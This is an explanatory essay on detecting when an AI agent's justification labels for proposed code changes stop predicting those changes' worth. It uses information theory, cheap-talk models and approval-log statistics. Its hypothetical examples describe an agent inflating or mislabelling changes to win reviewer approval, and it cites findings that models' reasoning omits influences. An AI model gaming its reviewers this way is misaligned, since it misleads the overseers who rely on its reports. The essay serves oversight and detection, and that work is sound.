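# Detecting when an AI's stated justification categories stop carrying information

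## Justification labels and what it means for them to carry information

A justification label is a reason, chosen from a fixed list, that accompanies a proposed action. Police stop forms, content-moderation notices and some AI systems that need permission before they act use such labels. A proposer puts forward an action, called a candidate, and a reviewer, who may be a person or a system, approves or rejects it. The label is supposed to save the reviewer work, but it can do so only if candidates with different labels differ in some way the reviewer cares about. If reviewers approve some labels more readily than others, a proposer that learns from approval can drift towards those labels whatever it is proposing. The labels then no longer help anyone tell good proposals from bad, even though they still look like reasons.

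For example, a software maintenance agent is an AI system that looks after a company's code and proposes changes to it. It gives each proposed change, or candidate, one of four labels: "security fix", "bug fix", "performance" or "cleanup". An engineer reads the label, reviews the change with varying care, and approves or rejects it. A database called the approval log records each candidate's label, the engineer's decision and, if known, what happened afterwards. A candidate's worth is whether the change is in fact good by the engineer's own standard, as an independent check or a later outcome would reveal. Approval is only the engineer's guess at worth, so the engineer may approve a bad change or reject a good one.

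These four labels are invented, but programmers already use similar lists. Under a convention called Conventional Commits, programmers begin the description of each code change with a type. As *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (2026) explains, "feat" marks a new feature, "fix" a repaired bug and "refactor" a change that does neither. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the software-hosting site GitHub, found that "feat" and "fix" accounted for two thirds of the agent-assisted changes it analysed. A short list loses some detail even when nobody has a motive to misuse it. For example, the convention allows only one type per change, so tests added with a new feature are labelled only "feat".

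### Information in bits

Entropy measures how varied the labels are. If $p(l)$ is the share of candidates with label $l$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(L) = -\sum_{l} p(l)\,\log_2 p(l).$$

Four labels used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four labels. If every change is labeled a "security fix", the entropy is zero. Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which introduced the measure to the study of communication, states that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain.

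Entropy depends on the labels alone, though. An agent that picked its labels by rolling a four-sided die would reach the full 2 bits. To find out whether the labels have anything to do with worth, one needs mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that knowledge of another removes. For worth $W$ and label $L$ it is

$$I(W;L) = H(W) - H(W \mid L),$$

where $H(W \mid L)$ is the uncertainty about worth that remains, on average, once one knows the label. Shannon showed that knowing one thing never raises the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information is never negative. It is zero only when the two are independent.

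Here is a case small enough to work by hand, with eight candidates and two of the labels.

| Label | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| "security fix" | 3 | 1 |
| "cleanup" | 1 | 3 |

Half of the eight are good, so before reading any label the engineer faces 1 full bit of uncertainty. Among the security fixes three in four are good, which leaves $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 \approx 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811$ bits. The cleanups are the mirror image and leave the same amount. The label has therefore removed $1 - 0.811 = 0.189$ bits. That sounds tiny, but an engineer who went by the label alone would judge six of the eight correctly, against an average of four by tossing a coin. (Read the counts as long-run proportions. Eight real candidates would be far too few to estimate anything.)

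The engineer can also see the change itself, and a label is worth reading only for what it adds to that. Write $X$ for the visible features, such as which files the change touches. Conditional information is the mutual information that remains once the reviewer knows them:

$$I(W;L \mid X) = H(W \mid X) - H(W \mid L, X).$$

Suppose that all four security fixes touch the login code and none of the cleanups do. The list of files then already reduces the uncertainty to 0.811 bits, and the label doesn't reduce it further. The conditional information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is still 0.189 bits.

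Conditioning on the list of files can also increase the information a label carries. Suppose changes labelled "security fix" are good when they touch the login code and bad elsewhere, the reverse holds for "cleanup", and all four combinations are equally common. Neither the label nor the list of files alone helps predict whether a change is good, but together they determine it. The mutual information between the label and whether the change is good is zero, while the conditional information given the files is 1 bit.

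Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, frame the same distinction in terms of decisions. They define a signal's value as the largest reduction it could bring in a decision-maker's expected loss. For a yes-or-no question under logarithmic loss, a standard penalty that falls hardest on confident wrong forecasts, this value equals the mutual information. They also prove that the ratio between a signal's value on top of what a person already knows and its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. Neither quantity can therefore replace the other, and someone who computes only the plain mutual information from a log may badly misjudge how much the labels help the engineer.

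### Four ways for a label to fail

The simplest failure is a constant label. If the agent calls everything a "security fix", the entropy is zero, and so is every other quantity defined above. Anyone can detect this by counting the labels. A constant label doesn't necessarily mean the agent did something wrong, because an agent assigned only to patch vulnerabilities would also produce one. Its labels would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose between candidates.

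Labels can also vary without any relation to the candidates, as with the four-sided die. Their entropy is then high, but they have zero mutual information with worth or anything else about the change. Wrong labels, however, can still carry information. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, a theoretical paper on scoring the reports of AI workers, observes that a constant annotation retains no information about the task while a one-to-one renaming retains all of it. If an agent always wrote "cleanup" on its security fixes and "security fix" on its cleanups, the mutual information would still be 0.189 bits. An engineer who had worked out the swap could use the labels, but one who took them at face value would judge only two of the eight correctly. Mutual information measures what a reader could extract from the labels, and a given reader may extract much less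 or be misled.

Even true labels are useless if they repeat what the engineer already sees. Researchers who study language models' explanations of their answers call such explanations vacuous. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. The answer is "refrigerator", and the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. This is true and supports the answer, but adds nothing. The paper's measure, a form of conditional information, counts only what an explanation adds beyond such a restatement, so vacuous explanations score low by design. Two earlier measures gave vacuous explanations quite high scores because they reward any explanation that helps a second model predict the answer.

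A redundant label only wastes a careful reader's time, but it can hurt the decisions of a reader who mistakes it for new evidence. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI's signal as independent of their own information when the two overlap, and they find conditions under which an informative signal makes that person's decisions worse than no signal would. In the running example, the engineer sees the login code, thinks "probably security", then reads "security fix" and counts the same clue twice.

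The main concern with an AI that learns from approval is a fourth failure, in which the label still predicts approval but no longer predicts worth. Some months after the example with eight candidates, the agent again labels four changes "security fix" and four "cleanup", but now two in each group are good. The engineer remembers when security fixes were usually sound, and still approves all of them and rejects every cleanup. The mutual information between label and approval is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, but between label and worth it is zero.

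This is easy to miss because the label and decision columns of the log are the same as when the labels worked. There are still four of each label, four approvals and four rejections, and the label still predicts the decision perfectly, as it always will when it settles the decision. The labels may well feel useful to the engineer, who decides by them. Only the worth column has changed, and many logs lack it, especially for candidates that the reviewer rejected. *RORA* (2024) describes a similar problem with scoring written explanations, where a bad explanation can score very high simply by restating the answer it is supposed to help predict.

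The failures can overlap. If the agent chose labels at random and the engineer trusted them, the labels would predict approval but not whether the change is good, as in this last case. But labels can show this pattern without being random. For example, the agent might learn that engineers accept "security fix" on any change that handles user input, and give all such changes that label. The labels would then follow a real feature of the code that has no bearing on whether the change is good.

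*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents and found that acceptance varied widely by type of task: 84.0% for routine chores, 66.0% for bug fixes and 55.4% for performance work. A proposer that could choose its own label might therefore improve its chance of acceptance by choosing a favorable one. The study contains no evidence that any agent did this, because a language model, not the agents, assigned the types.

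In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 performance fixes that agents had proposed and maintainers had merged (accepted into the code). By the study's criterion, 18 delivered the improvement they claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine showed no significant gain or made things slower. The researchers were also able to run 23 rejected fixes that had come with a measurement, and the claims of six held up. That test was rougher, with only three runs per fix, mostly on workloads that an agent had built. All 30 merged fixes came from the subset that also changed a test, so 9 in 30 should not be taken as the failure rate for agents' performance work in general. The results do show that a merged change labelled "performance" may not improve performance. The study did not examine whether the label had ever been a better guide.

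### Informative, honest and faithful labels

A label can be uninformative even when the agent giving it is honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, distinguishes honesty, which compares what a model states with what it believes, from accuracy, which compares what it believes with the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a football referee who wrongly believes that there has been a bribe, when the linesmen's reports are always correct. The referee's call is honest but not truthful. Similarly, a maintenance agent might sincerely mistake harmless tidying for closing security holes, and its honest labels could then be worthless to the engineer.

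Faithfulness is a separate property. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A justification label is faithful if the stated reason caused the agent to propose the change. A correct explanation can still be unfaithful because, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, the model may have reached the same conclusion through different reasoning.

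Suppose an agent proposes whatever changes are quickest to write, and a later step assigns each finished change the label that fits. The agent never proposes a change because of security, so the label "security fix" is unfaithful as a reason. The label still describes the change accurately, and it is also informative if real security fixes tend to be good changes.

Experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer and still carry information about that influence. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave two models problems that included hints. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The evaluation group METR then tested whether such reasoning was still useful. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative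 Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that a second model, which read the reasoning but never saw the hint, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases in which it had not.

Conversely, a label can be faithful but not informative. Suppose the agent searches the code for the word "password", rewrites whatever it finds, and labels the result "security fix" because it considers such code a risk. The label names the real cause of the proposal, but if these rewrites are no better or worse on average than the agent's other changes, it carries no information about their worth. Some laws require this kind of faithfulness. Under US credit rules, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets them, a lender that refuses an application must give reasons that accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", but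 need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that scored something irrelevant to repayment could meet that requirement by naming it.

Some tests of faithfulness measure how much information an explanation gives about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer a question and explain its answer, then asked other models to predict its answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the remaining possible improvement in prediction accuracy. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by inaction and killing four women by swerving. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved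 when the sexes were exchanged. An explanation that passed this test would help an observer predict what the model does next, but it could do so equally well for a model whose answers were mostly wrong, so the test doesn't measure what the engineer wants to know, which is the worth of the change.

That question is also easier to answer from records. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model's account of itself comes from a separate computation, which may or may not draw on whatever drove the original answer. If the account omits a known cause, the cause may have played no part in producing the account, or it may have shaped the account without being mentioned. The text looks the same either way, so a researcher has to look inside the model to tell which happened. An approval log contains far less than a transcript, so it cannot establish faithfulness, but if it includes worth, researchers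 can use it to test whether the labels were informative.

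## Theory: why labels lose information when approval depends on them

The maintenance agent knows things about a change that the engineer doesn't, and it gains when the engineer approves. Economists have modeled this arrangement since the early 1980s and found several reasons why a label that affects approval tends to become less informative. A model borrowed from biology gives a similar result for an agent that has no aims and just repeats what worked.

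### Labels that cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model. A sender with private information sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. If any message is free to send and nobody can verify it, economists call the exchange cheap talk. The model's predictions concern equilibria, which are pairs of habits, one for sending and one for responding, that neither side could gain by changing alone. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. (The original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem stands.)

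Suppose the importance of each code change is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The engineer wants to give each change a priority equal to its importance, the agent wants a priority 0.1 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives formulas that imply at most two labels can have different effects, one for importance below 0.3 and one for everything above it. The engineer responds to each label with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a change of importance exactly 0.3, the agent wants a priority of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. If the disagreement shrinks to 0.05, up to three labels can have different effects. If it is 0.25 or more, every label gets the same response.

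An agent that wants every change approved disagrees even more with the engineer who reviews them. Suppose 40% of the agent's changes are good, the engineer approves a change only if its chance of being good is above 50%, and the agent can label each change "essential" or "optional".

At first the agent labels good changes "essential" and bad ones "optional". The engineer notices the pattern and starts approving every "essential" change and rejecting every "optional" one. But now the agent can get a bad change approved by labelling it "essential", without penalty. If it labels every change "essential", only 40% of them are good, so the engineer rejects them all, including the good ones.

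No other way of using the labels avoids this. If the engineer approved one label more often than another, the agent would use only the first, so all labels in use must have the same approval rate. If that rate were above zero, the changes under every label would need at least a 50% chance of being good, but only 40% of all changes are good, so the engineer approves nothing. (If 60% of the changes were good, the same reasoning would end with the engineer approving everything.) The first step holds generally. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) explains that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the facts must expect the same payoff from every message it uses. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) adds that if the receiver also answers each message with one definite action, all the messages lead to the same action.

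The argument shows that the labels can't affect approval, but they can still carry some information. Suppose 40 of 100 changes are good, and the agent labels those 40 and 40 of the 60 bad ones "essential" and the other 20 "optional". Half of the "essential" changes are then good, which isn't enough for approval, and none of the "optional" ones are good. The label removes 0.17 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a change is good, but the engineer still rejects every change, so the agent has no reason to label differently.

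The outcome changes if someone can fix the labelling rule in advance and the engineer can rely on it. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) contrasts a sender that can commit to a rule like this, the case Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed in 2011, with one that can't. If the rule put "essential" on slightly fewer than 40 of the 60 bad changes, the engineer would approve every change with that label. That would mean nearly 80 approvals instead of none, although almost half of them would be mistakes.

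Real proposers and reviewers usually share some aims, so labels can keep some information. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives a three-state example in which the sender and receiver agree on the best action in one state and disagree in the other two. The sender's messages identify the first state but don't distinguish between the other two. Similarly, an agent might keep labelling documentation changes accurately, because it gains nothing by mislabelling them, long after "security fix" and "cleanup" have become interchangeable.

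*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that repeating the game can also support honesty, with equilibria in which the sender is truthful even though it always wants a higher action. The receiver rewards the honesty with a compromise, and the punishments that sustain this involve messages that reveal less. An engineer who never learns which labels were false could at best punish suspicious totals, which is the idea behind quotas on labels.

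### False labels that cost something

A false label usually has some downside for the proposer, who may be caught in an audit, have to fabricate supporting evidence, or dislike lying. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the agent in the 40% case, and a false "essential" makes it lose some amount on average, such as the chance of an audit times the penalty. If that loss exceeds 1, the agent does better by not lying, and "essential" stays reserved for good changes.

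Now let the cost be 0.3. Honest labelling can't last, because a false label would gain 1 and cost 0.3. Labelling every change "essential" can't last either, because the engineer would reject everything and the agent would incur the cost without getting approval. In equilibrium, the agent labels two thirds of its bad changes "essential". A change with that label is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the engineer is indifferent between approving and rejecting it. The engineer approves 30% of the changes labelled "essential", which makes the agent indifferent between lying and labelling honestly. If the cost doubles to 0.6, the approval rate doubles to 60%, but the agent still mislabels two thirds of its bad changes. In this two-label case, a moderate cost makes the engineer more willing to act on the label but doesn't make the label more accurate.

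Costs work more gradually in Kartik's model, which has a continuous scale of claims. The sender claims to be higher on the scale than it is, and the receiver, who expects this, marks every claim down. An honest sender would suffer the same markdown, so everyone has to exaggerate merely to be read correctly. Kartik calls this inflated language. With quadratic losses, the claim $\rho(t)$ from a sender whose true position is $t$ grows according to

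$$\rho'(t) = \frac{b}{k\,(\rho(t) - t)},$$

where $b$ is how far the two sides disagree and $k$ is how heavily lying costs weigh. Each sender must claim enough more than the one below to make imitation unprofitable. Eventually the claims reach the top of the scale, and everyone beyond that point bunches together. Kartik proves that under these assumptions complete separation is impossible however high the cost, although the bunched group shrinks as the cost rises.

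Take $b = 0.25$, where free messages carry no information, and $k = 1$. In a numerical solution of Kartik's equations, a change of importance 0.3 comes with a claim of about 0.52, and every change above about 0.66 comes with the maximum claim of 1. An engineer who knows the pattern can translate 0.52 back into 0.3, so the inflation loses information only above about 0.66, where every change gets the same claim. Kartik and colleagues had shown earlier that with no highest claim, full separation is possible at any positive cost of lying, because there is always room to exaggerate further. A short fixed list of labels, however, always has a highest claim, or at least a most favoured one.

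Generative AI can make a persuasive false justification much easier to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI tool for writing cover letters that a large online labour platform gave to some of its workers. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. Because callbacks are employers' decisions, the fall shows that employers relied less on tailoring. It is only indirect evidence that tailoring had become a worse guide to the worker.

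### Proposers who differ in how well they can game

The engineer can correct for an inflated claim only by knowing how much the proposer inflates. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines what happens when some proposers inflate more than others. Each proposer has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can do something more impressive. As the incentive to impress grows, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

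The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). There the observed figure is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\eta$ is the natural action, $\gamma$ the gaming ability, $\beta$ the weight that the decision-maker puts on the figure, and $m$ how easy the figure is to manipulate in general. Suppose two agents score the urgency of their own changes. One change has a natural score of 6, from an agent that can't game, and the other has a natural score of 4, from an agent with a gaming ability of 3. If $m\beta$ is 0.5 the engineer sees 6 and 5.5, which is the right order. If $m\beta$ is 1 the engineer sees 6 and 7.

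If natural scores and gaming ability are independent and have equal variance, the share of the variance in $x$ that reflects natural scores is $1/(1 + m^2\beta^2)$. That is 80% at $m\beta = 0.5$, 50% at 1 and 20% at 2. If every agent had the same gaming ability, gaming would raise every score by the same amount and the engineer could subtract it.

A decision-maker who knows all this can still put too much weight on the scores. With $m = 1$ and both variances equal to 1, taking the scores at face value ($\beta = 1$) gives an average squared error of 1, no better than ignoring them. Suppose the engineer repeatedly re-estimates the best weight, and the agents adjust each time. If the process settles, the weight is about 0.68 and the error is 0.32. Fixing the weight in advance at 0.59 lowers the error to 0.29, because the agents then game less. But the engineer has to stick to 0.59 despite the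 temptation to raise it, since once the agents have adjusted, the best weight for their scores is about 0.74.

Evidence from Brazil, however, suggests that higher stakes can make a measure more informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for top universities. When the stakes were high, score gaps between richer and poorer students widened, consistent with wealthy students preparing for the test, but the scores predicted college outcomes better. Frankel and Kartik allow for this possibility, noting that the ability to study for a test may itself help in later classes, in which case a college wants to measure some of what their model treats as gaming. The effect of raising the stakes therefore depends on whether skill at getting approval goes along with the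 quality being judged. It may for a student who studies hard, but it is harder to see why it would for an agent that has found a persuasive word.

### Drift without intent

None of this requires a scheming proposer, or even one that understands what the labels mean. Suppose an agent uses "security fix" and "cleanup" equally often and the engineer approves 80% of the first and 50% of the second. After each round, the developer retrains the agent on its approved proposals alone, so each label's share grows in proportion to its approval rate:

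$$p_{t+1}(l) = p_t(l)\,\frac{a(l)}{\sum_{j} p_t(j)\,a(j)},$$

where $a(l)$ is the approval rate of label $l$. The ratio of "security fix" to "cleanup" is multiplied by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ every round, and after five rounds it is $1.6^5 \approx 10.5$ to 1.

| Rounds of retraining | Share of "security fix" | Entropy (bits) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.96 | 68% |
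| 2 | 72% | 0.86 | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.71 | 74% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.56 | 76% |
| 5 | 91% | 0.43 | 77% |

The approval rate rises by 12 percentage points although the changes are no better. This assumes that the agent can put any label on any candidate change and that the engineer's approval rates stay fixed. If the agent could put "security fix" only on real security fixes, the same figures would mean that it had started proposing more of them, which might be what the engineer wanted.

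Labels that start out informative can lose their information in the same way. Suppose half of the proposed changes are always good, and the agent initially writes "security fix" on 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The approval rates stay at 80% and 50%, whether the change is good or bad, and the agent learns separately how to label each kind. After five rounds it writes "security fix" on 54% of the bad changes, and after ten rounds on 92%. The mutual information between the label and whether the change is good falls from 0.53 bits to 0.25 and then to 0.04. The agent still labels the two kinds at slightly different rates, but the engineer learns almost nothing from the label.

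The multiplication rule comes from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), which models users who pick their favourite among several generated images and a developer who trains the next generator on the picks. When users choose from many images, each image's probability is multiplied by its appeal relative to the average. Repeated rounds remove everything except the most appealing images. Mixing in some original data at each round prevents total collapse. In the two-label case, if half of each round's training data kept the original even split, "security fix" would level off at about 61%.

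Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, behaves similarly but not identically. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a common method called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. They derive a version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. *CGL* (2026) shows that variety falls under this method because outputs that are already common and earn above-average rewards get the largest boost. For ordinary gradient training, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a similar equation with an extra factor for how common each option already is. With two labels, that factor makes the pull strongest when both are equally common and weaker as one takes over. The direction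 of drift is therefore more dependable than the five-round timetable.

### When the reviewer stops believing the labels

The selection calculation holds the engineer's approval rates fixed, while the cheap-talk argument assumes the engineer knows exactly how the agent uses its labels. Most real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. With such a reviewer, a label can still predict approval after it has stopped predicting a change's worth, and this can last a long time if the reviewer rarely learns how changes turned out.

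Once the engineer catches on and ignores the labels, both have the same approval rate, so the multiplier is 1 and their shares stop changing. In Rad and colleagues' equations, too, training has no systematic effect on how often each option is chosen when rewards don't discriminate between them. If the engineer caught on after round three in the table, "security fix" would stay at 80% and the entropy at 0.71 bits. Catching on sooner would leave the labels more varied, but no more useful if the agent was choosing them at random to begin with.

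Labels that nobody believes can therefore end up in almost any pattern. Kartik notes that messages in pure cheap talk have no fixed meaning, which makes it hard to explain why language should inflate rather than just become empty. A tiny cost of lying removes the ambiguity. When the sender always wants to look as good as possible and the cost is close to zero, Kartik finds an equilibrium in which everyone makes the highest claim. Rad and colleagues find that among options that earn equally good rewards, training converges on whichever was most common at the start, so a label can take over because it was initially slightly more common than the others.

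### What each model predicts for a log

The models predict different contents for an approval log, and several of the differences would be visible in one. Only the last column requires a record of worth.

| Model | Label shares | Approval rates | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labels and a proposer that always wants approval, after Crawford and Sobel | Any pattern, even or lopsided | Equal for all labels in use | May differ between labels, but too little to change a decision |
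| Costly false labels, after Kartik | Too many of the top label, with lesser labels still in use | Higher for the top label | Lesser labels remain a good guide; the top one covers a mixture |
| Unequal gaming ability, after Frankel and Kartik | Claims rise once they count for more, and rise further for some proposers than for others | Follow the claims | The link between claim and worth weakens as claims count for more |
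| Selection with fixed approval rates, after Ferbach and colleagues | The favoured label gains every round | Stay unequal, while the overall rate rises | The gap between labels gives ever less information |
| A reviewer who has learned to ignore labels | Stay put or wander | Equal for otherwise similar candidates | Any pattern that remains has no effect on decisions |

A rising share of one label fits several of these rows, but it also fits an honest agent whose work has changed. Adding a new label to the list could help distinguish selection from strategy. Rad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can't amplify something a model never does. An agent that learns only from its own approved proposals would therefore be slow to adopt a label it had hardly ever used, while a proposer that understood what the engineer liked could switch to it the same day.

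## Statistics: measuring the loss in an approval log

If selection has degraded the agent's labels, they still predict whether a change will be approved but no longer predict whether it is good. Anyone with an approval log and some audits can check for this by counting. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes 1,000 changes in one quarter and 1,000 in a later one, and auditors independently check every change, approved or not (in practice, they would check a random sample). In each quarter, half of the proposed changes are good, so the overall quality of the agent's work is the same.

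| Label | First quarter: changes | Good | Approved | Later quarter: changes | Good | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "security fix" | 100 | 90 (90%) | 95% | 600 | 318 (53%) | 90% |
| "bug fix" | 300 | 210 (70%) | 70% | 250 | 125 (50%) | 60% |
| "performance" | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50% | 100 | 45 (45%) | 50% |
| "cleanup" | 400 | 100 (25%) | 30% | 50 | 12 (24%) | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 52.5% | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 75.5% |

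### From counts to bits

The entropy of the labels in the first quarter is $0.332 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.529 = 1.85$ bits, with one term per label in the order of the table. In the later quarter it is $0.442 + 0.500 + 0.332 + 0.216 = 1.49$ bits.

Because half of the changes are good, the uncertainty about worth before reading a label is 1 bit in both quarters. Subtracting the uncertainty that each label leaves, weighted by how common the label is, gives the information about worth:

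$$\text{First: } 1 - (0.1 \times 0.469 + 0.3 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.811) = 0.164$$

$$\text{Later: } 1 - (0.6 \times 0.997 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.993 + 0.05 \times 0.795) = 0.013$$

The calculation for approval is the same, except that the starting uncertainty depends on the overall approval rate. In the first quarter, this uncertainty is 0.9982 bits, of which 0.8455 remain once the label is known. In the later quarter, it is 0.8033 bits, of which 0.6682 remain.

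| Measure, in bits | First quarter | Later quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the labels | 1.85 | 1.49 | −19% |
| Information about approval | 0.153 | 0.135 | −12% |
| Information about worth | 0.164 | 0.013 | −92% |

Someone who judged changes by their labels alone would have judged 700 of the 1,000 correctly in the first quarter, but only 536 in the later quarter, barely better than tossing a coin. If the engineer's choices within each label were unrelated to the changes' worth, the number of bad changes approved would also rise, from about 213 to about 368.

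An investigator should look for the gap between the last two rows of the table. If the engineer had noticed the decline and stopped relying on the labels, the information they carry about approval would have fallen as well. Here it fell only 12%, and even that is misleading, because the engineer approved more changes in the later quarter, which left less uncertainty about approval to remove. As a share of that uncertainty, the label's contribution rose from 15% to 17%.

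Entropy can't reveal the gap because it depends only on how often each label occurs. Suppose the company had asked the agent to concentrate on security, and each label had kept its first-quarter share of good changes. The later quarter could then have the same label counts, and so the same 1.49 bits of entropy, but the labels would carry 0.122 bits of information about worth instead of 0.013. Most of the loss in the example therefore comes from shifts in those shares rather than in how often the agent uses each label.

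The distinction between entropy and mutual information also matters when choosing which of an AI agent's decisions to show a human expert. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SYNACT*, ran agents several times on each task and looked for points where the runs chose different actions. The entropy of those choices is high whenever the runs disagree, even if every choice leads to the same result, whereas the mutual information between the choice and the final result is high only if different choices are associated with different results. For the same amount of expert attention, selecting decisions by mutual information worked better than selecting by entropy.

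Of the remaining 0.013 bits, about 82% come from the 50 changes labelled "cleanup", which are still mostly bad, and only 12% from the 600 labelled "security fix". *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a theoretical paper on ratings, finds the same pattern when the pressure for top ratings grows without limit. The lower ratings that are still given are accurate, but buyers almost never see one, so the value of the rating system's information approaches zero. Comparing the best and worst labels can therefore overstate how informative the labels are. In the later quarter, 53% of security fixes are good against 24% of cleanups, but cleanups have become rare.

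### Small samples overstate information

Most companies couldn't audit 1,000 changes a quarter. With fewer audits, the plug-in estimate, which comes from putting the observed shares into the formula, tends to be too high. Even if the agent picks labels at random, chance will make the share of good changes differ slightly between labels, and the formula counts any such difference as information.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error. For $r$ labels, $s$ outcomes and $n$ audits, the average overestimate in bits is

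$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n \ln 2}.$$

With four labels and two outcomes, the expected overestimate is about 0.002 bits at 1,000 audits and 0.02 bits at 100. An audit of 100 randomly labelled changes would therefore show 0.02 bits on average, which is more than the later quarter's labels contain. Bâ gives a similar example from motor insurance, with three age groups and four levels of claim. Age carries about 0.014 bits about claims, and the expected overestimate from 100 policies is three times that.

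The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the expected overestimate. It lowers the two quarterly figures from 0.164 to 0.162 and from 0.013 to 0.010, which makes little difference to the comparison. If both quarters have the same number of audits and labels, the bias is about the same in each and largely cancels. Comparing samples of different sizes can be misleading. If the company audited 100 changes in one quarter and 1,000 in the next, the plug-in estimate would fall by about 0.02 bits on average even if nothing else had changed.

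The fall of 0.152 bits is also subject to random error. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.19. With only 100 audits in each quarter and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.28. A sample of that size can therefore reveal a fall this large, but not a moderate one.

The correction breaks down when there are many categories and few audits, which happens quickly when an analyst estimates conditional information by counting. If the engineer can see which of 50 directories a change touches, and the analyst calculates the label's information separately within each directory and averages the results, the expected overestimate is 50 times as large, or about 0.11 bits at 1,000 audits. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows how much worse the problem can get. When categories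 were few relative to the data, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits. When they were many, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2, although mutual information can never be negative. An analyst can at least see that a negative estimate is wrong, but some of the more elaborate corrections in the study failed without any such sign.

### Significant but nearly useless

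A permutation test checks whether the labels have any relation to worth. The analyst keeps the labels fixed, shuffles the audit results among the changes, and recalculates the mutual information. Shuffling destroys any real relation, so repeating this 1,000 times shows how much information chance alone produces. If only a few of the shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The average of the shuffled values also estimates the bias for labels that carry no information. To test conditional information, the analyst shuffles only among changes with the same visible features.

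With enough data, a formula can replace the shuffling. The G-test uses the statistic

$$G = 2n \ln 2 \times \hat{I}(W;L),$$

where $\hat{I}$ is the plug-in estimate in bits. If the labels are unrelated to worth, $G$ follows a chi-square distribution with $(r-1)(s-1)$ degrees of freedom, whose average equals that number. As Bâ points out, this is the same upward bias in another form. The chi-square distribution already allows for it, so an analyst should use the uncorrected estimate here, or else shift the cut-off by the same amount as the estimate. The permutation test is safer when some labels are rare. In a sample of 100 from the later quarter, for instance, only about five changes would be cleanups.

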